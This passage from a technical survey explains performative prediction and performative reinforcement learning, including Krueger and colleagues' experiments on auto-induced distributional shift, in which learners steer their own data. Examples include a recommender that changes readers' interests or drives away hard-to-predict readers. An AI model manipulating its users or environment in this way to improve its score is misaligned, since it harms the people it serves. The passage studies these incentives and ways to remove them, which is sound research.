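performative risk of θ = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term is the loss of the new model on the old data. The term in brackets is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data. Suppose the forecaster switches from 0.5 to 0. On the old outcomes, half of which are 1, this raises the error from 0.25 to 0.50. The new forecast's effect on the outcomes then lowers the error to 0.20. The error falls by 0.05 overall because steering lowers it by 0.30, while the change in learning raises it by 0.25.

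This is a useful way to separate skill from influence, but it depends on the baseline φ. It also requires data from before the change, or from a group that the new model didn't affect.

A firm with little performative power can't gain much from steering people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data. In their model of a market, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and competition between two firms with identical services can reduce the power of both to zero.

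Performative power resembles empowerment, since both measure what an agent could do, regardless of its goals. But empowerment measures how many different results an agent can choose between, while performative power measures how much one choice can change people. If a platform could only keep its current algorithm or switch to one that changed everyone's habits, it would have at most 1 bit of empowerment but high performative power.

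### Learners that shift their own data

A learning algorithm can end up steering its environment even if nobody designed it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

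Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner could gain later by giving something up now. In the first, it had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying in the next step and became easy to predict. In the second, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected.

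Ordinary learning methods almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this addition, learners in large populations often sacrificed present performance for an easier future, although the researchers hadn't changed the loss or the rewards. Learners that had made their own future easier scored better later, so they were more likely to be copied.

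Q-learning failed the second test without any such selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the reward for having cooperated before. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating now. The environment responded only to past actions, but because the agent's policy changed slowly, the agent learned as if the environment were responding to its policy.

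The researchers also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw were more likely to return. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers had built some shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it.

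Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any investment one learner made would benefit another. This worked in the two small tests, except in some settings where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work on the simulated news site.

### Policies that change the rules

Performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced in 2023, extends these ideas to agents that act over many steps. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its setting as a policy-dependent Markov decision process,

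M(π) = (S, A, P^π, r^π, ρ, γ).

S and A are the sets of states and actions, ρ is the distribution of the starting state, and γ is now the discount factor. Both the transition probabilities P^π and the rewards r^π depend on the policy π. For example, pedestrians may cross the road more boldly once they know that self-driving cars always stop.

Suppose V(π′, M(π)) is the value of policy π′ in the environment that policy π produces. A policy π is stable if no π′ has a higher value in M(π). An optimal policy has the highest V(π, M(π)), which measures each policy in the environment it produces. Researchers first concentrated on stable policies, which retraining can find. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) gave the first method that provably converges to an optimal policy in polynomial time. It estimates how small changes to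 the policy affect the reward, including through changes to the environment, and adjusts the policy accordingly.

The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every state to come up often enough. It also adds to the reward a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The policy is therefore optimal for the reward plus the bonus. If the environment responds strongly, the bonus may have to be so large that we learn little from the result about the original goal.

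Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether choosing at random among policies guarantees stability here, as it does for predictions. Such a mixture is locally stable if the agent can't gain by small adjustments, and globally stable if no other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture produces. Global stability can be impossible, but Mandal proves that a simple learning rule always approaches local stability, however abruptly the environment responds.

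In Mandal's counterexample, an agent has to survive a series of stages, choosing between two actions at each. One action is always safe, and the other has, say, a 50% chance of failure. The environment has two versions that differ in which action is safe, and it responds to each policy with the version in which that policy does worse. An agent that tosses a coin at every stage survives each one with probability 3/4, and survives ten with probability 5.6%. No policy can do better, because if a policy favours one action overall, the environment makes that action the risky one.

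Now suppose the agent alternates at random between two policies that choose almost evenly between the two actions, one very slightly favouring the first action and the other the second. Each version of the environment then occurs half the time. Changing the choice at a single stage gains almost nothing, so the mixture is almost locally stable. But always taking the first action would succeed with certainty in one version and 0.1% of the time in the other, which averages just over 50%. The mixture is therefore very unstable by the global standard, and Mandal proves that every other mixture also falls short of that standard by at least a fixed amount.

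An agent that acted on this comparison and always took the first action would survive with a probability of only 0.1%, because the environment would respond with the version in which that action is risky. The policy with the best achievable score is unstable here, and in the forecasting example the stable forecast had the worst score. Checking for stability means comparing policies as if the environment stayed the same when the policy changed, which leaves out the environment's response.
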